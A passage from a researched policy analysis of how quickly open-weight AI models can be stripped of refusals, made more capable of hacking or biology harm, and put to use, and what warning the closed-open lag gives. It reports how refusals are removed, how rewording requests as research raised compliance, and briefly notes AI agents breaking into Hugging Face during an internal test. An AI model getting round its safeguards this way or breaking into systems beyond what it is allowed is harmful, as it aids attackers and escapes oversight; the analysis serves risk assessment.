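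The title describes the 21 models as "leading", but they had at most 8 billion parameters, and Kimi K2 is more than a hundred times as large as any of them. The result also describes the worst case, in which an attacker tries many variations and keeps the best. That assumption is reasonable for someone with a private copy of the weights, who can fail repeatedly without anyone noticing, but the result doesn't measure how often a first attempt succeeds.

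For the ability check, the researchers used one general test to stand in for the others. They had some reason to, because when a model's score on it fell by a tenth or more, its scores for mathematics, coding, conversation and following instructions usually fell by as much. But none of these tests measures whether the model can break into a network or guide someone through a laboratory procedure.

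### How common are altered models?

Most people who want a model with its safeguards removed can download one. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing open-weight models, hosted more than 6,500 models in July 2026 whose tags indicated that someone had removed their safeguards. Many were still there in November.

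In May, the maker of the removal software told the Financial Times that people had used his program to create more than 3,500 altered models, which others had downloaded 13 million times. His count of models can't be compared with the count of website tags to measure growth, because his covers only models made with one program. Neither count measures how many people misuse the models, since one person may download the same model repeatedly and several uploads may be versions of the same original.

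Hugging Face's rules ban models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. It is less clear whether they cover a model that simply answers everything. The maker of the removal software told Stokel-Walker that it only turns a model into "an answering machine". In early October, the platform took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had openly marketed for offensive cyber work. The same person's other altered models stayed up, including another version of GLM-5.3 that users could download after accepting conditions. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one model and left others.

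A state that turns plutonium into metal does not save the next state any work, but once one skilled person has removed an AI model's refusals and published the result, the conversion time for everyone else is only as long as a download. Close monitoring of the hosting platforms therefore matters, although by the time an altered copy appears there, someone has already removed the refusals.

The copies vary in how often they still refuse harmful requests. Hadley's organisation, Tech Against Terrorism, included two of them in a July 2026 pilot test of 27 models. One complied with 89 percent of requests for help with terrorism and the other with all of them. The uploader of the remaining GLM-5.3 version claims, based on their own tests, that it refuses 7.5 percent of harmful requests.

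### When there is little to remove

For some models and some kinds of harm, no time is needed to remove safeguards because the model doesn't refuse in the first place. SaferAI, a French non-profit, gave GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, a series of tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology (biology with both peaceful and harmful applications), and the model refused none of them. Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports these results, citing an earlier TechCrunch report.

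CAISI, the US government centre that evaluates advanced models, got somewhat more favourable results for GLM-5.2 than SaferAI did, and called the model's safeguards "mixed". Like SaferAI, it found that they allowed help with developing cyberattacks, but it also found that they blocked some sensitive biological questions, though fewer than American models did. The results may differ because the two groups asked different questions. CAISI also found GLM-5.2 potentially harder to trick with clever wording than other Chinese open-weight models, but added that this doesn't matter much when people run the model privately, because they can circumvent the safeguards anyway.

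GLM-5.3 refuses some requests, but not reliably. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time in simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards in place. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has a commercial reason to publicise the contrast. But the UK government's AI Security Institute found much the same pattern when it evaluated recent open-weight models for hacking ability, with safeguards barely hindering its tests.

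Users can sometimes get dangerous content without altering a model's weights, because even models that refuse can be inconsistent. In Hadley's pilot, which mixed closed and open-weight models, the testers asked each question once and did not try again after a refusal. Only 57 percent of the answers were full refusals. In another 15 percent, the model warned that the request was dangerous but supplied the content anyway. When the testers changed only the stated reason for a request, from causing harm to doing research, compliance rose from 17 to 42 percent.

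A model that rarely refuses can help defenders as well as attackers, because security staff often need to ask questions that a cautious model would refuse to answer. When AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, the company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. This benefit makes it harder to treat the absence of refusals as simple negligence, but it does not explain why a developer would also leave out refusals for biology.

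### Willing is not the same as able

Being able to remove a model's refusals in minutes does not mean being able to build a weapon in that time, because removing refusals gives the model no new knowledge or skill. Hadley describes a model's ability as the upper limit on the help it can give, and its willingness as what matters most within that limit.

Removing safeguards can also make a model less capable. When Hossain and colleagues dropped their rule about preserving ability, some models looked very harmful by their compliance scores but had lost so much competence that they might have been of little use to an attacker. A test that only counts refusals would rank such models among the most dangerous. Hadley likewise warns that altering the largest models is uncertain and often degrades them, so the release dates of altered versions can make the threat look more advanced than it is.

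Because of this gap, developers can also protect a model by leaving dangerous material out of its training data, so that the model still lacks the information if its refusals are removed. The UK AI Security Institute and its research partners found that this could resist harmful fine-tuning more than ten times as effectively as defences added after training. Ethayarajh doubts that it is a full solution, since a model trained without information about a danger may also fail to detect when someone is using it for harm. An attacker can also try to put the missing information back, which is part of the next stage of conversion.

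The developers seem to accept that people will be able to remove a published model's refusals. Google told the Financial Times that this is a known challenge for all open models and pointed to its safety evaluations before launch. A person close to Meta said that it too assesses what its models can do before releasing them. Those evaluations are useful only if they cover the model as a misuser could alter it. The UK AI Security Institute therefore recommends that auditors with full access to the weights fine-tune a model for harm and measure the worst it can do before the developer decides whether to publish it.

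### What removable safeguards still do

The same institute thinks protections are worth including even if people can easily switch them off. Its staff argued that the filters developers publish alongside a model can prevent accidental harm, stop unsophisticated misusers, and give companies something to build into their own products. The argument also applies fairly well to refusals. Someone who types a dangerous question into an ordinary app usually gets the model as its developer trained it, and a person acting on impulse may give up after a refusal.

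The value of safeguards against casual misuse depends on how easily people can find an altered copy of the model. The Financial Times noted that the altered versions online are accessible to people with little technical skill. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but he distinguished this from distributing altered models to everyone without restriction. Taking such models off the main platforms would not stop those criminals, but it would make casual misuse harder.

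A model's size also gives some protection for now. A person at home can run an altered model with a few billion parameters but not one with 2.8 trillion, the size of the largest recent releases. Hadley calls this a logistics barrier rather than a safety property. Somebody with enough hardware could run an altered version of a large model in a country that tolerates it and sell access to anyone who opens an account.

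## How quickly can a released model be made more capable of harm and put to use?

Nobody appears to have published how long it takes to add dangerous abilities to a released model. The closest published figure is a budget from a 2025 test, in which OpenAI assumed an attacker who could spend a million dollars or more on computing. Times for putting a model to use have been published only for hacking, where an open-weight model took no more than 48 hours and about $1,000 to turn published security fixes into a working attack. There is no such figure for biology, where physical work would take much of the time.

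### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers studied how dangerous someone could deliberately make the larger one. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, point out that developers usually tested how often a new open-weight model refuses harmful requests, which reveals little about a version that someone has altered. They therefore removed the larger model's refusals, then trained it to be as capable as they could make it in biology and, separately, in hacking. They did not publish the altered versions.

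OpenAI assumed an attacker who understands machine learning, has strong training infrastructure, can collect specialist material and can spend, for example, a seven-figure sum in dollars on computing. That is more than 800 times the highest published cost of removing a model's refusals. The assumed attacker cannot build a model of this quality from scratch. Zhang (2026) argues in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that developers routinely leave such assumptions unstated and should specify six attributes of the attacker before testing, including money, technical skill and time horizon. OpenAI specified the money and skill but published no duration for either its own training or the attacker's.

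The researchers compared the altered model with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with o3, then a leading closed model from OpenAI. They chose o3 because OpenAI had already rated it below the level it calls High. A model at that level in biology can give novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, towards creating a known biological threat.

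In biology, the training raised the model's scores substantially on many tests, partly because it had stopped refusing and partly because it had become better at the subject. It still scored below o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own tests, where it was one point ahead. It was also worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, a weakness the researchers had specifically tried to fix. In further tests run with help from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, the altered model scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek's model with web access.

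The same effort achieved very little in hacking. Scores on professional-level competition puzzles rose by less than the margin of error, and no version of gpt-oss beat o3. None of the models succeeded in simulated computer networks without hints. gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. It mostly failed for reasons such as managing its time badly, struggling with its tools and giving up too early.

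Repeated attempts could partly make up for the lack of skill. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to reach a 75 percent success rate on the professional puzzles. A well-funded attacker might be able to run that many when searching published code in private, but hundreds of failed attempts on somebody's live system are likely to attract attention.

OpenAI's internal safety advisory group reviewed the results and concluded that the altered model did not reach High in either field, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). That conclusion helped persuade the company to publish the weights. The researchers cautioned that their training dataset was fairly small and their software tools were simple, so a more elaborate effort might have made the model more capable. They also left the rival open-weight models unaltered, so the study underestimates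 how dangerous those could already be made.

A developer that asks only whether its model adds much to what people can already download could approve every release in a long series, each slightly more dangerous than the last. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and say that developers should also look at the absolute level of risk.

Newer models have since overtaken every model in the study, and the hacking results have aged worst. By September 2026, Fasano and colleagues were reporting that GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. (An exploit is a program or technique that takes advantage of a flaw in software.)

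A would-be hacker would have done better to wait for a newer model than to train an existing one. OpenAI's evidence suggests that spending a seven-figure sum on training gpt-oss in August 2025 would have produced a model no better at hacking than o3. By waiting a year, the hacker could instead download GLM-5.3, which Z.ai published in August 2026. For hacking, the time needed to add ability may therefore depend less on fine-tuning than on how soon the next open-weight model appears. This is less clear for biology, where the training did help.

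### Moonshot's removal of hacking data

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, removed cyber-related material from the training data and practice tasks for Kimi K3.1 Pro but kept general coding. The company said it wanted to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. The week before, China had proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools, so the company may also have had a legal reason to hold back.

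Moonshot used its own test of finding and exploiting software flaws to measure the effect of the cuts. A version trained without them solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, while the version it meant to publish solved 81.0 percent, so the cuts doubled the failure rate from 9.5 to 19 percent. The reduction is real but small compared with Moonshot's progress since its previous model, Kimi K3, which solved 33.3 percent, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

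Constantin also gives Moonshot's score for a rival open-weight model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which solved 85.7 percent. K3.1 Pro would have scored higher than that model on Moonshot's test if not for the cuts, which put it behind. Moonshot could therefore say that it had not made open-weight models more capable of hacking than the best already available, even though K3.1 Pro was much better at hacking than the company's previous model.

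Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro through its apps and paid service on 23 October 2026, and its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* promised that day to release the weights by 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that the weights were on Hugging Face. Outsiders therefore had nearly two weeks to try the model before its release became irreversible, although checking whether further training restores a missing ability generally requires the weights.

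The UK AI Security Institute has tested K3.1 Pro, but nobody appears to have published how long it would take to restore what Moonshot removed, or how much it would cost. If retraining only restored what was removed, the attacker would gain 9.5 points on Moonshot's test. That may be a modest gain, and the attacker might do better to wait for the next model.

### How long does data filtering hold up?

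The published evidence on filtering comes mostly from biology, and none of it shows how many days filtering would delay an attacker. The UK AI Security Institute found that filtering had a tenfold advantage over later defences, which means more work for the attacker. The time this takes depends on the attacker's computing power and on how easily they can find the missing material.

OpenAI's results are less encouraging. The company had cut several biology-related sources in gpt-oss's training data roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability for which OpenAI had made no such cut. After the researchers trained both models not to refuse, the two scored about the same on biology, so the cut had apparently made little difference.

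They drew the hopeful conclusion that an attacker might not gain much quickly by feeding biology texts back into the model. They also conceded that restoring the most hazardous documents, which OpenAI had filtered out separately, might produce gains that their own training did not. The British and American findings are compatible, because reducing the amount of text on a subject is much milder than removing its dangerous parts altogether.

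Filtering also matters less when a model can search the web. Wallace and colleagues attributed most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and giving the model a web browser. Material that a developer filters out may still be online, and whoever runs the model decides whether to connect it to the internet.

Hacking looks like the harder subject to filter, because so much of it is ordinary programming skill, which a developer can't filter out if it wants to sell a good programming model. gpt-oss failed at hacking mainly because it was bad at long tasks in general, so a model that gets better at long programming tasks will probably also get better at hacking, even if its developer includes no hacking material. Moonshot's scores fit this explanation, since K3.1 Pro solved more than twice as many tasks as K3 even after the cuts.

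### From security fix to working attack

The best published measurements of how quickly a model can be put to use concern security fixes. When a software maker corrects a flaw, the corrected code is often public before the update reaches users. An attacker who studies the correction can work out what was wrong and attack people who don't have the update yet. Security specialists call the time between the fix becoming public and the update reaching users the patch gap. Exploiting it used to take a lot of time and expertise, so few attackers could do it.

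The research group Epoch AI tested whether an open-weight model had changed that. The team gave GLM-5.3 only the information that was public when each new version of the Firefox browser came out, and up to 48 hours to work (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*). The model produced a working attack on each of the six versions that Mozilla, Firefox's maker, released between 17 September and 26 October. Its fastest attempt took 12 hours. The attacks let an attacker read files on a user's computer once the user loaded a web page. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing.

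Epoch's researchers did not need to remove GLM-5.3's refusals first. They presented the task as a security exercise, and the model complied. None of the companies that ran the model for them, including Z.ai, intervened. The researchers also didn't need their own hardware, because they paid a company to run the model, as an attacker can.

The $1,000 figure excludes preparation. Epoch spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including early trials and building a realistic offline environment. An attacker might not need all of that preparation but would probably need some of it, so the figure fits the IAEA's fully prepared adversary better than a beginner. It also covers only the steps up to a working attack, much as the IAEA's conversion time covers only the steps up to finished metal parts. A criminal would still have to draw people to the page and profit from whatever the attack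 collected.

Success also depends on the target. Similar attacks on Google's Chrome browser failed, although Epoch spent around $100,000 on computing for those too. Ament and colleagues don't treat this as strong evidence that Chrome would withstand better instructions or a stronger model. The attacks on the most recent versions of Firefox also relied on a separate, unpublished flaw. Epoch reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October. The fix should make later attacks of this kind harder.

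Closed models could already do similar work, and faster. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had released only to selected defenders, on 18 Firefox fixes and 21 fixes to the kernel, or core, of Windows. Anthropic reports that the model produced eight working exploits from each set. The first demonstration of a Windows flaw took 31 minutes and the slowest exploit took about 5.7 hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). According to The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows AI needs hours not weeks to build exploits*, Anthropic concluded that one person could now work through a month of fixes in "a single afternoon" for a few thousand dollars.

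The two studies are not directly comparable. Mythos Preview succeeded on fewer than half of the Firefox fixes it tried, whereas Epoch needed only one way into each version and could ignore fixes that led nowhere. An attacker, like Epoch, needs only one usable flaw.

An attacker can begin this kind of attack each time a software maker publishes a fix. The model's release date matters only because anyone can attempt such attacks from then on. Firefox and Chrome now send out updates every week. If an attacker starts work on the day of one update and needs the full 48 hours, and the next update contains the fix, the attacker still has five days to use the attack. The IAEA's monthly checks on plutonium metal leave a similar kind of gap.

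Unlike nuclear inspectors, software makers control when the clock starts. Ament and colleagues advise them to keep fixes private until release and to release them faster. This protects against any attacker and doesn't depend on detecting misuse first. It works less well if models can also identify fixes in compiled programs whose source code is not public. Mythos Preview did this with Windows, though Epoch has not tested whether open-weight models can.

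The same ability is useful to defenders. The organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Moonshot argues that open-weight models let more organisations inspect their own software, including older systems that get little attention. Zhang is less confident, because an attacker needs only one success while defenders have to cover everything. He cites an early poll in which experts leaned towards attackers having the advantage, at least in the short term. Ament and colleagues take no position on the overall balance. However, as defenders find and fix more flaws, they also give attackers more published fixes to study until users install them.

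### Why biology is different

GLM-5.3 could do all of its work on Firefox inside a computer, where it could test an attempt and immediately try again if it failed. Building a biological weapon still requires physical laboratory work, which faster computing does not speed up.

Published tests do not come close to covering that work. Wallace and colleagues measured written answers, and they describe most of their biology tests as harmless stand-ins for the difficult steps. A high score is evidence that a model knows something useful, but it does not show whether a novice with that model would succeed, or how soon.

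Zhang lists three ways developers and others assess these dangers: automated tests, probing by experts, and trials that measure how much a model helps people. Only the trials could give even a rough estimate of how long it would take to put a model to harmful use, and they would have to use harmless substitutes, because measuring the whole process would mean making the weapon.

No official assessment appears to estimate how long it takes to make a released model more capable of harm and put it to use. CAISI's biology results for GLM-5.2 concerned which questions the model would answer, which is an earlier stage. According to Zhang, governments have so far mostly required developers to be open about such risks instead of prescribing technical measures. Zhang draws on the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, a joint effort by more than 100 independent experts and 30 countries. Developers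 can meet a transparency requirement without measuring how long misuse would take.

The lack of an estimated conversion time for biology does not mean that conversion would be slow. Zhang notes that in February 2026 Anthropic acknowledged it could not confidently rule out that its closed model Claude Opus 4.6 could help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Physical work, a serious obstacle for a novice acting alone, is a much smaller one for a government with laboratories and trained staff. A single estimate for biology would therefore mean little unless it were tied to a particular kind of actor.

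### The published times and costs

The table lists these figures beside those for removing refusals. "Unknown" means nobody appears to have published a measurement. The rows describe different models and attackers, so adding their times would not give a total conversion time.

| Stage | Domain | Published time | Published cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing refusals from Llama 3.3 | General | Under 10 minutes | Unknown | The Irish Times |
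| Removing refusals from Gemma 4 | General | Within 90 minutes of release | Unknown | The Irish Times |
| Removing refusals from GLM-5.3 | General | Unknown | About $1,200 | Vonk |
| Adding ability to gpt-oss | Biology | Unknown | Seven-figure computing budget (assumed) | Wallace and colleagues |
| Adding ability to gpt-oss | Hacking | Unknown (little ability gained) | Seven-figure computing budget (assumed) | Wallace and colleagues |
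| Restoring what Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro | Hacking | Unknown | Unknown | None |
| Using GLM-5.3 to attack Firefox | Hacking | 12 to 48 hours | About $1,000 per version, within a project costing over $100,000 | Ament and colleagues |
| Using Claude Mythos Preview (closed) to exploit Windows flaws | Hacking | Up to about 5.7 hours per exploit | A few thousand dollars for a month of fixes | Axios; The Decoder |
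| Using any model to help make a weapon | Biology | Unknown | Unknown | None |

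## How much warning does the lag between closed and open models give?

In 2026, researchers estimated that leading open-weight models were about two to six months behind closed ones in general ability, and four to seven months behind in hacking. The conversion times published so far range from minutes to days, so nearly all the warning comes before the weights are public. This warning helps only those who hear about a dangerous ability early and can prepare before an open-weight model catches up.

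### Why a closed model gives notice

As long as only closed models have a dangerous capability, their developers can restrict who uses it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) therefore treats the lag before open models catch up as time to prepare, when defenders can use the strongest closed models to find and fix weaknesses.

Anthropic tried to use the lag this way in April 2026, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders. Fasano and colleagues explain that the company wanted them to have a head start over attackers. In the same analysis, which Anthropic published on 29 September, they wrote that similarly capable models "have now arrived", meaning GLM-5.3. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) had reported that model's launch on 17 August, so the head start lasted about four months and ended six weeks before the analysis came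 out.

A rival closed model can also shorten defenders' head start. Within weeks of Mythos Preview's announcement, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed a simulated attack on a company network in two of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for Mythos Preview. No earlier model had completed it. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the defenders' advantage was disappearing faster than expected. But OpenAI could still restrict access to GPT-5.5, so defenders lost less than they would have if an equivalent open-weight model had been released.

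### How long is the lag?

The published measurements share a basic method. Researchers test an open-weight model, find the earliest closed model that did about as well, and count the time between the two releases.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, used two kinds of test. The first was 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need ten years' security experience. The models had five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were both released four months earlier, in February.

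The second kind was the cyber range, a simulated network that a model must attack from start to finish without help. One of these, The Last Ones, is the company network that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had completed. It has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. Here GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. Combining the two results, AISI put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

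AISI regards the ranges as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls partway through a range lacks hacking skill or loses track of long tasks. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

Epoch AI measures general ability with an index that combines many tests into one score. In May 2026, it found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Its October 2025 estimate was three months.

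Epoch built a separate version of the index for hacking. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reports that GLM-5.3 was the top open-weight model on this version in October 2026, and that the best closed models had reached its score six to seven months earlier. *Open-weight models*, a list of Epoch AI's findings, also includes a lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning test that uses photographs of furniture assembly.

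*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent figure, based on a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. It counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached a given score to when an open-weight model with that score became downloadable. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December, with no better open-weight model available, the gap had grown to 93 days.

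| Measured by | Published | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Visual reasoning | About 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | 64 days at release, 93 days a month later |

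### Why the figures differ

Much of the difference comes from the ability tested. Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind on Raschka's general measure when its weights came out in July, but official testers found it far behind the best closed models at hacking. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of an Anthropic model. The Decoder suggests this may explain the gap, because Kimi K3 would have learned less about hacking if those outputs mostly covered general knowledge and programming. That explanation is conjecture and depends on the accusation being true. If it is right, a closed model's public release helps its rivals catch up, and restricting access could lengthen the lag.

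The measured lag depends on the choice of test, even within hacking. When two models both score close to the maximum, the test can't show how far apart they are, so the measured lag comes out too short. Epoch AI found this problem in many of the tests first used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5. Mythos Preview's full lead in developing exploits became clear only on harder tests.

Scores are also imprecise, and a small change in an open model's score can shift the calculated lag by months. Epoch gave Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, a score of 151.6, with an uncertainty range of 148.4 to 159.3. The bottom of that range is below the score of GPT-5, from August 2025, and the top is above that of GPT-5.5, which came out three days after Kimi K2.6. The closed models' scores are uncertain too, and the errors may partly cancel out, but a lag calculated for one model is less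 reliable than an average over several.

Finally, AISI and Epoch measure the lag to different end dates. AISI compares release dates. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe Epoch's hacking result as a match with closed models "from 6-7 months ago", which suggests they counted back from October. GLM-5.3 was released in August, so counting to its release date would give a lag about two months shorter, closer to the lower end of AISI's range. The release date is the better endpoint for estimating warning, because preparation time ends when the open model is released.

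### How soon did governments test the new models?

To use the lag, a government has to know when an open-weight model has caught up. The official evaluations of three recent models show how long that took.

| Model | First available | Weights published | Official hacking evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 27 July | 23 July, updated 12 August |
| GLM-5.3 | Mid-August 2026 | August | 17 September |
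| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October 2026 | 4 November | 8 December |

The evaluation of Kimi K3 was the only one published before the model's weights were released. Moonshot first offered the model through its own service. A week later, the British and American institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), four days before anyone could download the model.

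The testers found Kimi K3 significantly less capable than the best closed models. On a set of 41 flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser, it never took full control of the program, while the best closed models did so for 20 of the 41 on average. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, so the testers judged it able to attack small, poorly defended company networks once someone had given it access. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

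Testing the model this quickly made the results less thorough. Because of the way Moonshot hosted it, the institutes could run only some of their tests, and they based their overall estimate of its hacking ability on a single test. The test networks also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Still, a rough result four days before publication is a more useful warning than a precise one a month after.

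The finding was soon out of date. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out 100 days after those of Kimi K3, and AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the model matched Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, from June, on three new ranges with stronger defences than the older ones. One of these, Doing Life, is a small company network with antivirus software on every machine. Kimi K3.1 Pro completed it in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). With so few attempts, that difference means little. Neither model finished the hardest range.

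Faisal (2026) adds in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* that a successful run cost about $42. AISI switched off Mythos 5's safeguards for the comparison but used Kimi K3.1 Pro as Moonshot offers it. Kimi refused nothing, even though Moonshot had cut hacking material from its training.

AISI concluded that the lag had "broadly held" since July, while open-weight models had become better at hacking. A constant lag can therefore give less protection each year, since defenders have the same few months to prepare for a more capable attacker. AISI published this result 46 days after the model became available and 34 days after its weights did. It didn't need to wait for the weights because it tested the model through Moonshot's paid service, but building and checking new ranges also takes time.

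### Weaknesses of the lag as a warning

The average lag is a poor basis for planning because some open models arrive much sooner. The open-weight releases that Raschka lists were 64 to 175 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, had the longest lag, but defenders who planned for a lag that long would not have been ready for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which arrived sooner. Cochran wanted nuclear inspectors to plan around the shortest conversion time in each range, and the same reasoning favours planning around the shortest lag here. The shortest lag for hacking in the table is four months.

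Nobody can measure the lag until an open-weight model has caught up, which is too late for a warning. Past lags help predict the next one only if progress continues at a similar pace. In July, AISI warned that its figures did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps in hacking that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in the spring. On AISI's new ranges, Kimi K3.1 Pro now matches a closed model that is later and stronger than either of those. The lag could also be zero, because the company with the best model could publish its weights on the day of release.

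The measured lag also starts at public release, although laboratories often have a stronger model before they release it. Raschka notes that they may have reached the same scores earlier in private. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 came from an internal OpenAI test, and the model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI had never released. The potential warning is therefore longer than the measured lag, but outsiders get the extra time only if the laboratory tells them about the model before release.

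An open-weight developer also has access to its model before it publishes the weights, and a government with influence over the developer may too. The measured lag doesn't account for this earlier access.

People with little hardware can wait longer than the lag between closed and open models, since Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for running Kimi K3. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip matched the best closed models within a year. Renting access to a large model removes much of this delay.

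### Whom does withholding a model delay?

The lag gives defenders an advantage only if withholding an AI model delays attackers more than it delays defenders. Commey examines when that happens, using a mathematical model to compare four policies: keeping an AI model closed, giving it to selected defenders before publishing it, publishing it with removable safeguards, and publishing it with almost none.

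Commey distinguishes sophisticated attackers from opportunistic ones. Sophisticated attackers, such as a government agency or a large criminal group, may be able to steal a comparable model, buy access through an intermediary or use a foreign model. Opportunistic attackers have fewer alternatives, so withholding a model delays them most. Small organisations that need to defend themselves often have few alternatives too. If sophisticated attackers find substitutes faster than these defenders do, withholding a model gives the attackers access for longer than the defenders they threaten.

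The Hugging Face break-in shows how restrictions on closed models can slow a defender. The company wanted AI help to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder, but commercial closed models refused because the records contained real attack commands, so it turned to GLM-5.2. Commey cautions that this is one company's account, with no controlled comparison, and that it does not show that publishing more models would have prevented the attack.

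For a policy of giving defenders early access, the model calculates the chance that a defender has protection in place before a sophisticated attacker finds a substitute and before the model becomes public. Let *d* be the rate at which defenders put protection in place, *s* the rate at which attackers find substitutes, both per year, and *w* the length of the window in years. Then:

chance of success = *d* / (*d* + *s*) × (1 − e^(−(*d* + *s*)*w*))

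The first part is the chance that the defender would win the race if the window never closed. The second is the chance that either side finishes before the window closes.

In Commey's example, defenders take two years on average (*d* = 0.5), attackers take three months (*s* = 4), and the window lasts a year. The defenders' chance of success is about 11 percent. Extending the window forever would barely help, because their chance can never exceed one in nine.

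The formula also shows roughly how much the measured lags matter. Commey's main scenario assumes that defenders need about five months on average and attackers about a year. At those rates, a four-month window succeeds about 50 percent of the time and a seven-month window about 63 percent. If defenders work at half the speed, the four-month figure falls to about 30 percent. In this scenario, halving defenders' speed lowers the success rate more than shortening the window from the top of AISI's range to the bottom.

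Commey acknowledges that all of these rates are illustrative assumptions. Commey's model also treats the two sides' progress as independent, which is doubtful when one new open-weight release can help both at once. The model does not settle which policy is best. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, publishing with safeguards performed best in 44 percent, early access for defenders in 31 percent, keeping the AI model closed in 18 percent and publishing with almost no safeguards in 7 percent. The share for keeping it closed ranged from 8 to 32 percent depending on how widely Commey varied the assumptions.

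The model is more useful for identifying what nobody has measured, namely how long a particular attacker needs to get a substitute and how long a defender needs to turn access into working protection. AISI's lag is only the time between two releases. Commey also points out that AISI's range for 2025 came from internal tests, with no public breakdown by model.

Commey proposes that developers tie early access to results, such as tested fixes and protected systems, instead of a number of months. Little information about those results is public. Defenders found 10,000 vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview, but that count does not show how many fixes have reached users. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that passes flaws found with AI to the government and companies that need to fix them, but the announcement did not include repair times. Commey argues that without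 such records, nobody can tell a real head start from "privileged access that never became protection".

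## What changes when the weights are stolen?

The lag between closed and open models gives no warning if a closed model's weights are stolen. The thief has the model's abilities at once, and the developer may discover the theft late or never. Published accounts describe which attackers developers try to stop, but they rarely cover how soon developers would notice a theft.

### An inventory with nothing missing

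Stealing weights resembles diverting nuclear material more closely than publishing them does. The thief has to take them secretly, without the owner's consent, and someone could notice the theft while the data is being transferred out. The owner can also keep an inventory. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) contrasts weights, which a developer can isolate as a single digital object, with research know-how, which is held in code, documents and people's heads.

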